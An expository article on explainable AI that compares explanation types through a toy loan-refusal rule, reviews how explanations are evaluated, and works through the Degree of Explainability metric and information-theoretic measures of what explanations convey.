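# How much explanations of AI systems tell their users, and how much is enough

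## What can an explanation of an AI system tell its user?

An explanation of an AI system is information given to a person about why the system produced a certain output, or how it produces outputs in general. The need for explanations comes mostly from machine learning, where an algorithm fits a model's rules to data and engineers don't write them by hand. The model may have billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as reasons. Explainable AI, a research field that has grown quickly since about 2016, develops methods for supplying those reasons. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour, or aspects of these, in terms a human can understand.

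That definition sets no minimum. Even a little information about one aspect of the model qualifies, so two explanations of the same output can differ greatly in how much a person learns from them.

### One refusal, explained five ways

Suppose a lender uses a model that approves applicants only if their income is at least 30,000 and they have had at most three recent credit enquiries. (An enquiry goes on a person's credit file when a lender checks the file, usually because the person has applied for credit.) The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 34,000 and five recent enquiries. Real credit models are far more complicated, but here the reader knows the whole rule and can check what each explanation contains.

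| Form of explanation | What the applicant might receive |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Income: 0. Recent credit enquiries: 1. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With three enquiries instead of five, we would have approved you. |
| Similar past cases | We refused an applicant with an income of 35,000 and five enquiries. We approved one with 33,000 and two. |
| Higher-level concept | Our decision turned on signs that you are seeking a lot of credit. |
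| Rationale | You have made five credit enquiries recently and we accept at most three. Your income was high enough. |

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One method, baseline Shapley, starts from a reference applicant whom the lender approved, say with an income of 40,000 and one enquiry. It switches the values one at a time to those of the refused applicant and averages the effect of each switch over every possible order. Lowering the income to 34,000 does not change the decision in either order, while raising the enquiries to five turns approval into refusal in both, so enquiries receive the whole score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a version of this method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to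 give when refusing credit. The applicant learns from the scores which input led to the refusal, but not that the limit is three enquiries. The zero for income may also mislead the applicant into thinking that the lender ignores income.

The scores are harder to interpret when both conditions fail. For a second applicant, with an income of 25,000 and five enquiries, the same calculation gives each input a score of one half. The model would still refuse this applicant if only one of the conditions were met, although a reader might take the scores to mean that meeting one would go halfway towards approval.

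The counterfactual explanation gives the number that the attribution lacks. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, single out this form for its well-defined objective of finding the smallest change in the input that would alter the prediction. They add that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful but of no practical use, for instance if it requires the applicant to be a different age. Our applicant can meet the condition by waiting, since old enquiries eventually stop counting as recent. But the letter doesn't mention the income floor, so an applicant who waits for the enquiries to lapse and meanwhile takes a job paying 28,000 will be refused again without warning.

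An applicant who is shown past cases has to infer the rule from them. The two cases in the table fit a limit of two, three or four enquiries, and they also fit the absurd rule that the lender turns away anyone earning 34,000 or more. An explanation that uses a concept gives the applicant someone else's inference without the details behind it. Grouping inputs under a familiar idea helps when a model has hundreds of them, but this model contains only a count of enquiries, and "seeking a lot of credit" is an interpretation of that count. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers have no precise definition of a concept, which makes such claims difficult to test.

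A rationale is written in ordinary prose, so it can include the entire rule or none of it. The one in the table is the most complete of the five explanations, but it still omits the minimum income. The weakness of a rationale is that nothing about its form ensures that it reflects how the model reached its output. This is a serious problem when a language model writes a rationale for its own answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such text can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

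### One decision, the whole system and the product

All five letters explain a single decision, which makes them what researchers call local explanations. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a rejected loan application as their example of a local explanation, and suggest that people need global ones for scientific understanding or detecting bias. The global explanation of the lender's model is the two-part rule. Anyone who has the rule can work out why the lender refused this applicant, but this one refusal isn't enough to work out the full rule.

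A global explanation is much harder to give for a large model. Publishing every parameter and operation would be complete in a sense, but Nauta and colleagues note that completeness has to be balanced against keeping the explanation short enough to absorb. Most of the methods they reviewed explain single predictions, so they are a poor fit for auditors, who want to know whether a system as a whole meets some standard. In the research seminar report *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) conclude that global explanations help auditors most, though a single odd local explanation can be the first sign that something is wrong.

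As general disclosure, the lender might also state on its website that it uses an automated system, who supplied the system, what data it holds and how often its predictions of default are correct. An applicant may have good reason to want this information, but it doesn't explain why the model refused this application or what the rule is.

### Faithful, informative, understood

An explanation has three properties that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the system actually did. Informativeness is how much it gives the person receiving it, the explainee, that they did not already know. Being understood is how well the explainee can make sense of it. The lender could write letters that have any one of these properties and lack the other two.

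A lender could refuse an application with a letter that reads "y = 0 because x ∉ A, where A is the set of applications we approve". This explanation is faithful to the model, but it is circular, since it amounts to refusing the application for not being one the lender approves. Most applicants also could not read the notation.

Next, suppose the lender prints "reason 17" on some letters, and its internal manual defines reason 17 as a short time at the present address. The model does not use addresses, and the software prints 17 exactly when an applicant has more than three enquiries. The official reason is therefore false, and an applicant without the manual cannot understand the number. Yet somebody who compared enough letters with the applications behind them could work out which failed condition the number indicates. The letter therefore carries information about the model, even though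 it is neither faithful nor understood.

Finally, the lender could send every refused applicant the sentence "You have not been in your job long enough". Anyone can follow it, but it is false, and because everyone receives the same sentence, it does not distinguish one refusal from another. The applicant understands the sentence but misunderstands the model. In a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, the philosopher Timo Speith asks researchers to state whether they are measuring understanding of the explanation or of the model.

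The research literature has mostly discussed a related contrast between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but wrong account of the model's reasoning. They also invent a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information in the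 background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background will look wrong to a doctor, but it correctly reflects how the flawed classifier works.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes calling an explanation faithful if people who have seen it get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This definition can be tested, but it makes informativeness part of faithfulness. The circular letter would fail the test even though it is true, because it doesn't help anyone predict the model's answers. The letter with reason 17 could pass once an observer had learned the pattern.

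Even in the narrower sense, researchers have no single test of faithfulness. Two common tests use the inputs that an explanation identifies as important. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's support for its output when those inputs are removed, so a large drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs are kept, so a small drop is better. Suppose again that an applicant has an income of 25,000 and five enquiries, and the refusal letter gives the enquiries as the only reason. If the enquiries are replaced with the reference applicant's single one, the model still refuses the application because of the income, so the letter gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. The model also refuses if the enquiries are kept and the income is replaced instead, so the letter gets a perfect score for sufficiency.

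Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens because it is unclear what the explanation claims. "Enquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on the enquiries, or that the enquiries were enough to cause it, and only the second is true for this applicant. They use the setting to decide which claim matters. For example, a US lender that refuses credit has to name the factors it actually scored, but need not say how or why they counted against the applicant.

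### What one might count

One of several ways to measure how much a letter conveys is to count the questions a reader could answer from its text. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of sorting explanations by the question they answer, such as "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to". The counterfactual letter covers how to get approved but not how the model works in general.

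What an explanation tells its user could also be measured in bits about the output. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the lender approves half of all applicants, a stranger who can tell from a letter's wording that it is a refusal gains one bit. The false sentence about job length provides that bit as easily as a true reason would. This is label leakage, in which an explanation reveals the system's answer but not how the system reached it.

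The researcher could instead count how many new cases the reader predicts correctly, which measures simulatability. A reader of the counterfactual letter will probably expect a refusal for someone with 40,000 and four enquiries, which is right, and an approval for someone with 28,000 and one enquiry, which is wrong. Or the researcher could test readers before and after they see the letter, for example by asking whether the lender has a minimum income, and measure how much they learned. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish this actual understanding from perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand.

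The last candidate is better decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by the expected improvement it makes possible, or brings about, in a stated decision. Our applicant has to choose between waiting and trying another lender at once, which would add a sixth enquiry. The bare attribution may be enough for this choice, even though it would be a poor basis for predicting other people's results. The five measures can therefore rank the same explanations differently, and there are many more. Speith's review of 160 publications found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explanations.

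### Who does the testing

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three kinds. In the first, real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. This gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. In the second, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. The third involves no people and computes a proxy for quality, such as how short the explanation is. They thought this kind most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the type of model or explanation.

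Jacovi and Goldberg give a reason besides cost for leaving people out. They hold that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. This is a good argument about faithfulness, but it does not apply to whether anybody understood the explanation or learned from it, and most published methods come with no evidence from people on those points.

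Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned testing or feedback involving people. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included a human evaluation, or 0.7% of the original total. This is almost certainly an undercount, because the search would miss studies described only in the body of a paper, and its terms included "user test" and "human evaluation" but not the common term "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%.

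Counts based on the papers themselves are higher. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about one paper in twenty overall. A third of the papers supported their method only with examples that looked reasonable. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 more recent papers from three machine learning conferences. It found that 11% reported a user study and 56% reported a test of faithfulness. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample, so the percentages are approximate. The same method found user studies in 19% of papers from a computer vision conference and 20% of papers from a language conference, both in 2025. Between a tenth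 and a fifth seems a fair estimate of the share of papers with user studies at the main technical conferences. Neither count covers human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

Existing tests vary in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted did not report how many people took part. Many others asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable, which measures their opinion of it rather than what they learned.

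## Can the information be measured from the explanation's text alone?

Researchers could use a computer to score an explanation from its text, which would avoid an expensive study with people. In *An objective metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2023) propose one such score, the Degree of Explainability (DoX). It measures how many basic questions, such as why, how and who, a text can answer about chosen aspects of its subject, and in how much detail. With the same settings, the same text always gets the same score. Sovrano and Vitali hope DoX can help check whether the explanations that come with an AI system satisfy the law.

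### Explaining as answering questions

The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory of explanation. As Sovrano and Vitali summarise it, to explain something is to answer a question with the intention of making someone understand. Philosophers of language call this an illocutionary act because, like a promise, it depends on the speaker's intention. Not every answer is an explanation. If someone asks how you are, replying that you are good explains nothing, but replying that you are happy because a journal has accepted your paper also answers the unspoken question of why.

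Software cannot detect an intention, so Sovrano and Vitali instead measure how explanatory a text is by the extent to which it answers basic questions besides the main one. They recognise that this changes what they are measuring, and they distinguish an explanation from "explainable information", the material somebody could use to explain. A sentence about electrons changing orbitals and emitting photons is explainable information even if the reader has never heard of an orbital. To explain the same thing in Achinstein's sense, a speaker has to consider what the listener already knows. DoX measures only the material, so a text's score does not depend on what its reader knows.

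The other philosophical source is Rudolf Carnap's account of explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, as when a physicist replaces "warm" with a temperature. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to serve most of the same purposes, exact, and fruitful, which Sovrano and Vitali take to mean useful in many other explanations. When they apply these criteria to texts, similarity becomes how much of the text concerns the chosen aspects, exactness becomes how closely its statements answer a given question, and fruitfulness becomes how many different questions it helps to answer. They admit that this is not what Carnap meant by exactness. The borrowing is loose in general, because Carnap was judging concepts rather than passages of prose. It gives them reasons for choosing these criteria, but only evidence from readers could show that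 the resulting number measures how well a text explains.

### From questions to a score

The calculation needs a list A of aspects that the text ought to explain and a list Q of basic questions. Combining "why" with the aspect "stroke" gives the question "Why a stroke?". The calculation treats the text as a collection of short statements, called details. Each detail d has a pertinence p(d, q, a), a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how well it answers question q about aspect a.

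The cumulative pertinence is the sum of these numbers over all the details about one aspect, leaving out any below a threshold t:

P(q, a) = Σ p(d, q, a), over the details d about a with p(d, q, a) ≥ t

DoX averages the result over the aspects, separately for each question. Writing |A| for the number of aspects:

R(q) = Σ P(q, a) / |A|, over the aspects a in A

Strictly, then, DoX is a profile, with one number for why, another for how, and so on. To rank two texts, Sovrano and Vitali average the profile into a single figure:

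Average DoX = Σ R(q) / |Q|, over the questions q in Q

The first formula is a sum and the other two are averages. Extra details about an aspect can therefore raise the score without limit, while adding an aspect that the text does not cover lowers it.

The paper's software, DoXpy, first uses a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to split the text into clauses. It stores each clause as a subject, an object and a template with gaps for the two. For example, one template describes part of the heart not getting enough of something, with "angina pectoris" as the subject and "oxygen" as the object. Filling the gaps produces a short statement, which serves as a detail. One long sentence can yield several overlapping details.

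The software then combines every aspect with a fixed set of 25 question forms. Eight are single words: what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why. Linguists use these to represent the meaning of a sentence as a record of who did what to whom. The other 17 come from research on how the parts of a text connect, and include "what is the result", "in what case" and "despite what". "What if", the question that a counterfactual explanation answers, is not on the list, though "in what case" comes close. Sovrano and Vitali believe that people can rephrase more specific questions using these forms.

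The software estimates pertinence with a language model that converts each question, and each detail together with its source passage, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train such models to give similar embeddings to a question and its correct answer. Pertinence is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. The software drops details that score below the threshold, which Sovrano and Vitali set at 0.15 after trying it on their test systems. When two of the remaining details are too alike, it keeps only the more pertinent one.

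They ran the software on a sentence explaining that angina happens when part of the heart does not get enough oxygen, and scored it on six aspects, including heart, stroke and angina. The average DoX was 0.29, with 0.57 for both "why" and "how" and zero for "who". A sentence about a journal accepting an article would score zero on the same aspects, because no clause in it concerns any of them.

### A worked example

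Sovrano and Vitali illustrate the arithmetic with a sentence saying that people take aspirin for pain and inflammation because it inhibits the production of prostaglandins. The aspects are aspirin, pain, inflammation and prostaglandins, and for simplicity the only questions are why and how. The pertinence values are invented for the example, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Aspect | Detail | Why | How | Result |
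|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | Treats pain and inflammation | 0.8 | 0.6 | Kept |
| Aspirin | Treats pain | 0.7 | 0.5 | Dropped as a duplicate |
| Aspirin | Treats inflammation | 0.7 | 0.5 | Dropped as a duplicate |
| Aspirin | Inhibits prostaglandins | 0.6 | 0.8 | Kept |
| Pain | Aspirin treats pain | 0.4 | 0.3 | Below the threshold |
| Inflammation | Aspirin reduces inflammation | 0.4 | 0.3 | Below the threshold |
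| Prostaglandins | Aspirin inhibits them | 0.6 | 0.8 | Kept |

Two details about aspirin remain. Their pertinences add up to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for why and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for how, so the average for aspirin is 1.4. Prostaglandins have one remaining detail and an average of 0.7. Pain and inflammation each get zero. The average DoX of the sentence is (1.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.525.

If the software kept the two duplicates, aspirin would score 2.8 for why and 2.4 for how, an average of 2.6. The total would rise by 57%, to (2.6 + 0 + 0 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.825, although the reader would learn nothing more. The score also depends on the threshold. At 0.15, the value the authors used in their own experiments, pain and inflammation would score 0.35 each, and the sentence would get 0.7 even without the duplicates.

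### The tests on two systems

Sovrano and Vitali tested the measure on two demonstration systems. One predicts heart disease and is meant for help-desk staff who decide whether a caller should speak to a doctor. It explains the predicted risk with a feature attribution covering measurements such as cholesterol. The other decides on loan applications and lists the factors an applicant would most need to change to get a different decision.

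They first computed DoX for each system's page with and without the explanation, using two language models to estimate pertinence and no human participants. They then used two of their own earlier experiments, with 192 participants in all, in which some people saw only the system's page and others also had extensive background material. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from the language model MiniLM and the second from the Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder.

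| What was added | System | Average DoX before | Average DoX after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Credit approval | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.83 / 0.63 |
| The explanation | Heart disease | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| Background web pages | Credit approval | 0.50 / 0.22 | 7.45 / 6.41 |
| Background web pages | Heart disease | 0.17 / 0.09 | 8.65 / 9.03 |

The rise in the first two rows was almost inevitable, because Sovrano and Vitali removed the part that gave the factors to consider for changing the result and their relative importance, and both were among the aspects for the credit system. They themselves call this comparison an exceptional and naive case.

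The experiments with people are more informative. For the credit system, 103 people recruited online took a seven-question quiz. Of the two groups, one of 51 people had only the page with the decision and the list of factors, while the other 52 could also click on words to open short overviews compiled from 58 web pages. The group with the overviews did better on the five questions whose answers were not on the page itself (p = .007, meaning that if the overviews made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about 7 of 1,000 such experiments).

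For the heart system, 89 students at an Italian university took an 18-question quiz, and the bare page lacked the answers to 15 of the questions. About 20 students used each of four versions:

- the bare page;
- the page with a document of more than 50 printed pages attached;
- the page with clickable overviews that answered only why and how questions;
- the page with full overviews and a search box.

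Readers of all three richer versions did better on the 15 questions than readers of the bare page. The p-values were .003 for the long document, .02 for the limited overviews and .0002 for the version with the search box. The long document is the most useful comparison because it was not interactive, so its readers' advantage must have come from the content.

This is still weak support for the measure. People do better on a quiz when they have a text containing the answers, and a much cruder measure, such as a word count, would also have predicted which version did best. The bare page had about a hundredth of the information in the other versions. Most of the questions were also about medicine or credit rather than the AI system, such as what LDL is, how an account becomes delinquent and which type of heart disease is most common in the United States. The bare page already answered the three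 questions about the patient's predicted risk. The quizzes therefore mainly tested how much people could find out about medicine and credit, and they provide little evidence on whether a higher DoX goes with a better understanding of why a system produced its output.

A stricter test is whether quiz scores rise in step with DoX. Sovrano and Vitali report moderate positive correlations (Pearson 0.62, Spearman 0.63 and Kendall 0.55), but none was statistically significant (p = .38, .37 and .28). Pearson and Spearman correlations of this size have such p-values when there are only four data points, too few to establish a trend. They nevertheless conclude that their experiments confirm the hypothesis that a higher DoX means greater explainability. They also say that DoX cannot fully replace user studies, and recommend it as an early check during development. The heart experiment shows why user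 studies are still needed. Its three richer versions had the same DoX because they drew on the same material, even though one was a searchable tool and another a document of more than 50 pages.

### Truth and length

The formulas don't depend on whether a statement is true. Suppose the lender in the earlier example writes that it accepts at most four recent enquiries, when the real limit is three. The false letter answers the same questions about the same aspects as the true one, so it should get about the same score. Sovrano and Vitali accept this and regard truth and explainability as separate properties. They point out that science has produced high-quality explanations that turned out to be false, and they say that DoX should always accompany a measure of correctness. This is reasonable for documentation that an expert has already checked, but it helps less with a language model's rationale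 for its own answer, since inventing more details about the right aspects would raise the score.

Longer texts also tend to score higher, because cumulative pertinence is a sum. Sovrano and Vitali reply that the sum is necessary, because a mean would not let them compare a short text with one that contains many more details. With a sum, however, the score has no maximum, since nobody can know in advance how many details a text might contain.

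Removing duplicates reduces the problem and can change the scores greatly. In *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability*, Sovrano and Vitali (2022) used an earlier version of the software to compare the credit system with and without its explanation. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the system scored 24.00 without the explanation and 32.02 with it. A year later the scores were 0.19 and 0.63, a change they attribute to improvements that prevent duplication. The explanation raised the score by a third in the earlier version and more than tripled it in the later one. A DoX score therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same version of the software.

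A filter for duplicates cannot remove distinct details that the reader does not need. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2023) provides some evidence on how length affects readers. The researchers examined how six online platforms explain their rankings of products, hotels or websites, which an EU regulation requires them to do. Three legal experts rated the documentation from 1 to 5 against a checklist. Google's 52 documents, about 87,000 words in total, averaged 2.1. Bing's 16 documents, about 15,000 words, averaged 3.5. The researchers also asked 134 members of the public to rate the documentation of Booking or Tripadvisor, and only 55 of them spent more than five minutes reading it. A long text may well contain answers to more questions, but many readers will not read far enough to find them.

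### Who chooses the questions and the aspects

The average gives every question the same weight, so "whose" counts as much as "why". In 2022 Sovrano and Vitali called this approach naive. In 2023 they cited research suggesting that people who use AI systems care most about why, but they kept the equal weights because any ranking of the questions would be somewhat subjective. But equal weighting is also a judgement about what matters, and different users ask different questions. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), which scores explanation methods against the EU's main law on AI, also uses equal weights by default, though its formula allows unequal ones.

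The scores for individual questions raise a more basic doubt, which is that the similarity of the embeddings may mostly reflect whether a text is on the right topic, and only slightly whether it answers the question. When MiniLM estimated pertinence, the credit system's page with its explanation scored 0.84 for why, 0.78 for where and 0.77 for whose. It is hard to believe that a loan decision and a list of factors answer "where" almost as well as "why". The Universal Sentence Encoder's scores were further apart, but in a strange order, with 0.67 for when and 0.41 for why. Sovrano and Vitali are reassured that both models gave higher averages to the fuller texts. That gives some support to the average, but the two models' scores differ on which questions the text answers, and this is the part of the measure that comes from Achinstein.

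The choice of aspects can matter even more. The heart system's page scored 0.79 under MiniLM with aspects based on what the explanation was designed to cover, but only 0.17 with aspects taken from the quiz. A lender that could choose its own aspects could easily improve its results. If the aspects are income and credit enquiries, the false letter about not having been in a job long enough scores zero, because it mentions neither. Adding employment to the list would give that letter some credit and lower the scores of the truthful letters.

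Sovrano and Vitali answered this objection in 2022 by arguing that even if a person chooses the aspects, the software still measures the score objectively for whatever list it receives. This is true, so two people with the same list will get the same score, but they cannot learn from it whether the list is right. Their better suggestion is to take the aspects from legal requirements, for example by listing the main features that a system used in a decision. The lender would then have less freedom to choose favourable aspects. They leave open how high a score should be to count as compliance, so nobody can yet use the measure to determine whether an explanation is sufficient.

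### Later uses on legal documents

Later work applies DoX, as part of a larger tool, to answers taken from a document, so the length of the whole document matters less. In the study of online platforms, Sovrano and colleagues turned the regulation into a checklist of 17 questions for marketplaces and travel sites and 19 for search engines. For each question, their software retrieved up to 20 relevant passages. The language model GPT-4 then discarded the passages that did not answer the question and combined the rest into one answer beginning with yes or no. The software computed the DoX of this answer and multiplied it by the pertinence of the best passage. In the researchers' example, the statement that rankings are based on algorithms is relevant to how a ranking works, but it should score lower than one that names the factors the algorithms consider.

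The tool's yes-or-no answers matched the majority of the three legal experts 63.89% of the time, the same rate as ChatGPT 3.5 working alone. Random answers matched 54.63% of the time. The tool's result is not evidence for DoX, because GPT-4 produced the yes-or-no answers. The researchers tested the scores separately and found that they were significantly lower for questions where the experts had judged the documentation inadequate. The rank correlations with the experts' judgments were between 0.46 and 0.54 for DoX, pertinence and the product of the two, and the product's was the highest. This test is more relevant than the quiz results, because the experts were judging whether a text answered specific questions about how a ranking system works.

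In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) used the same tool, now called DoXpert, on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They drafted documents for a credit-approval system and a system that predicts medical costs, and checked them against 65 questions. After using the tool to find and fill gaps, they asked three legal experts to review the results. The tool's yes-or-no answers matched those of most experts in 96.9% of cases for the credit system and 84.6% for the medical one. Answering yes every time would have matched in 93.9% and 81.5% of cases, because the revised documents answered most of the questions.

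The DoX scores were higher where all three experts agreed with one another than where they disagreed (p = .014 for the two systems together). The difference was significant for the credit system but not for the medical one. This is a different result from the one for online platforms, because experts can agree that an answer is missing as well as that it is present. Filling the gaps had roughly doubled the length of both documents, from about 10 pages to about 20. The researchers reply that wordiness is not known to harm compliance, and suggest adding an automatic summariser for organisations that want shorter documents. In both studies the tool is meant to find weak passages before an expert reads the document, not to replace the lawyers. For that purpose, the scores must rank answers sensibly but need not show how much explanation is enough.

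## How many bits does an explanation carry about the system's output?

A Degree of Explainability score does not depend on what the reader already knows. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can take this knowledge into account. It measures how much an explanation reduces the reader's uncertainty about the system's output, usually in bits.

### Entropy and mutual information

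Entropy is the measure of uncertainty. If an outcome Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), over the possible values y

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has only 0.72 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a certain outcome has none. The mutual information between an explanation E and the outcome is the average drop in entropy:

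I(E; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

Here H(Y | E) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who has E. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives the same definitions and warns that such quantities do not directly show what caused an output.

Suppose that, in the earlier lender example, 80% of applicants meet the income condition and 62.5% meet the condition on enquiries, independently of each other. The lender then approves 0.8 × 0.625 = 50% of applicants, so someone who knows only these rates has 1 bit of uncertainty about an applicant's outcome. Learning that the applicant fails on enquiries removes all of it, while learning that they pass, which happens 62.5% of the time, leaves an 80% chance of approval and therefore 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.625 × 0.72 = 0.45 bits, so learning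 the enquiries result provides about 0.55 bits of information about the outcome.

Among applicants who know whether their own income passes, the 20% who fail on income already know that the lender will refuse them. The outcome for the other 80% depends only on the enquiries, which they have a 62.5% chance of passing, so it has an entropy of 0.95 bits. The average uncertainty across both groups is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 bits. Learning the result on enquiries removes all of it, so the same news now provides 0.76 bits on average, with 0.95 bits for those whose income passes and none for the rest.

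| What the person already knows | Bits from the income result | Bits from the enquiries result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| The income result | 0 | 0.76 |
| The enquiries result | 0.45 | 0 |

Here a better-informed person can learn more from an explanation than a less-informed one, because the two facts determine the outcome only in combination. The choice of scale also matters. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) divides the mutual information by the entropy of the outcome, which gives the share of the uncertainty that an explanation removes. On that scale, the enquiries result removes 55% of the uncertainty for the stranger and 100% for applicants who know their income result.

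### Choosing an explanation for a particular user

The values in the lower two rows are conditional mutual information, the information that an explanation adds to what somebody already has. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, propose this as the measure of an explanation:

I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e)

The explanation is e, the system's prediction is ŷ, and u is a "user summary", a number that represents the user's view of the case before seeing the explanation. It might be the prediction of a simpler model the user has in mind, or a single feature the user would notice, such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph of a face. The best explanation is the one with the highest value among those simple enough for the user to follow. If the lender may disclose only one result, the best choice in the table is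 enquiries for a stranger or someone who knows the income result, and income for someone who knows the enquiries result. A person who knew every feature and could run the model would learn nothing more about the prediction from either result.

Their algorithm makes this choice for numerical predictions. It assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution and that the prediction and the user summary are both weighted sums of them. The information then depends only on variances:

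I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ log₂ (variance of ŷ given u ÷ variance of ŷ given u and e)

An explanation that cuts the remaining variance to a quarter is therefore worth one bit. The most informative explanation consists of the features that, together with the user's own summary, predict ŷ with the smallest squared error. To find them, the algorithm needs a sample of cases with the features, the prediction and the user's summary of each. It fits the equation

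ŷ ≈ αu + Σ βᵢxᵢ

while allowing at most s of the weights βᵢ to differ from zero, and the features with non-zero weights become the explanation. Checking every possible set takes too long when there are many features. Jung and Nardelli therefore suggest the Lasso, a standard form of regression that pushes many weights to exactly zero. It can find the right set if the features are only weakly correlated with one another and with u.

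The algorithm picks one set of features for the whole sample, so a given user sees the same features in every case, with different values. The user also has to supply a numerical summary of each case, which is demanding. Jung and Nardelli tested the algorithm on predicting the brightness of a point in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby points, and they calculated the summary as the average brightness of those points. They print no results and refer readers to a code notebook for them. Their contribution is the principle that the value of an explanation depends on what the user already knew. They offer no evidence that people learn more from explanations chosen in this way.

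*MCIR* (2026) uses conditional mutual information for feature attribution, conditioning on related features instead of the user's knowledge. A feature gets credit only for the information it adds about the prediction beyond a chosen group of similar features. If the lender's model used both credit enquiries and loan applications, which usually rise together, each would get little credit for the information it shares with the other.

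### Separate scores for the input and the answer

An explanation can carry information about the case or about the answer. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, treat these as two communication channels. The first runs from the input X to the explanation E, and they call its mutual information, I(X; E), the explanation's relevance. The second runs from the target Y, the answer to be explained, to E, and they call its mutual information, I(Y; E), the explanation's informativeness. A refusal letter that only repeated the applicant's name and address would have high relevance and no informativeness.

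They tested the idea on 12,000 pairs of sentences from the e-SNLI dataset. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They compared words that people had highlighted as important with free-text explanations from ChatGPT, which received both sentences and the label and had to continue after the word "because". The scores measure how much a text conveys about the dataset's own label, since no system had made a decision to explain.

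Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for text, so Zhu and Rudzicz estimated them from embeddings of the texts, which the DoX software also uses. To estimate relevance, they trained a program to match explanations in a batch with their inputs, which it can do only if the explanations carry information about those inputs. The estimate is the logarithm of the batch size minus the matching error, so with 64 explanations in a batch it cannot exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The best examples reached this limit, so their true values may be higher. To estimate informativeness, they trained one simple predictor of the label on the embeddings and another on random noise, and measured how much better the first did.

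The averages below, converted to bits, are for embeddings from two language models.

| Explanation | Relevance (OpenAI) | Relevance (RoBERTa) | Informativeness (OpenAI) | Informativeness (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 4.92 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| ChatGPT's text | 4.15 | 0.00 | −0.003 | 0.046 |

The same highlighted words had a relevance of nearly 5 bits with one embedding and less than a tenth of a bit with the other, so the figures evidently depend more on the embedding used to measure them than on the explanations. The informativeness scores are also implausibly low. Three labels can carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and a person who sees only the highlighted words "man" and "woman" can make a good guess that the sentences contradict each other. The value of −0.003 reflects imperfect predictors, because true mutual information is never negative.

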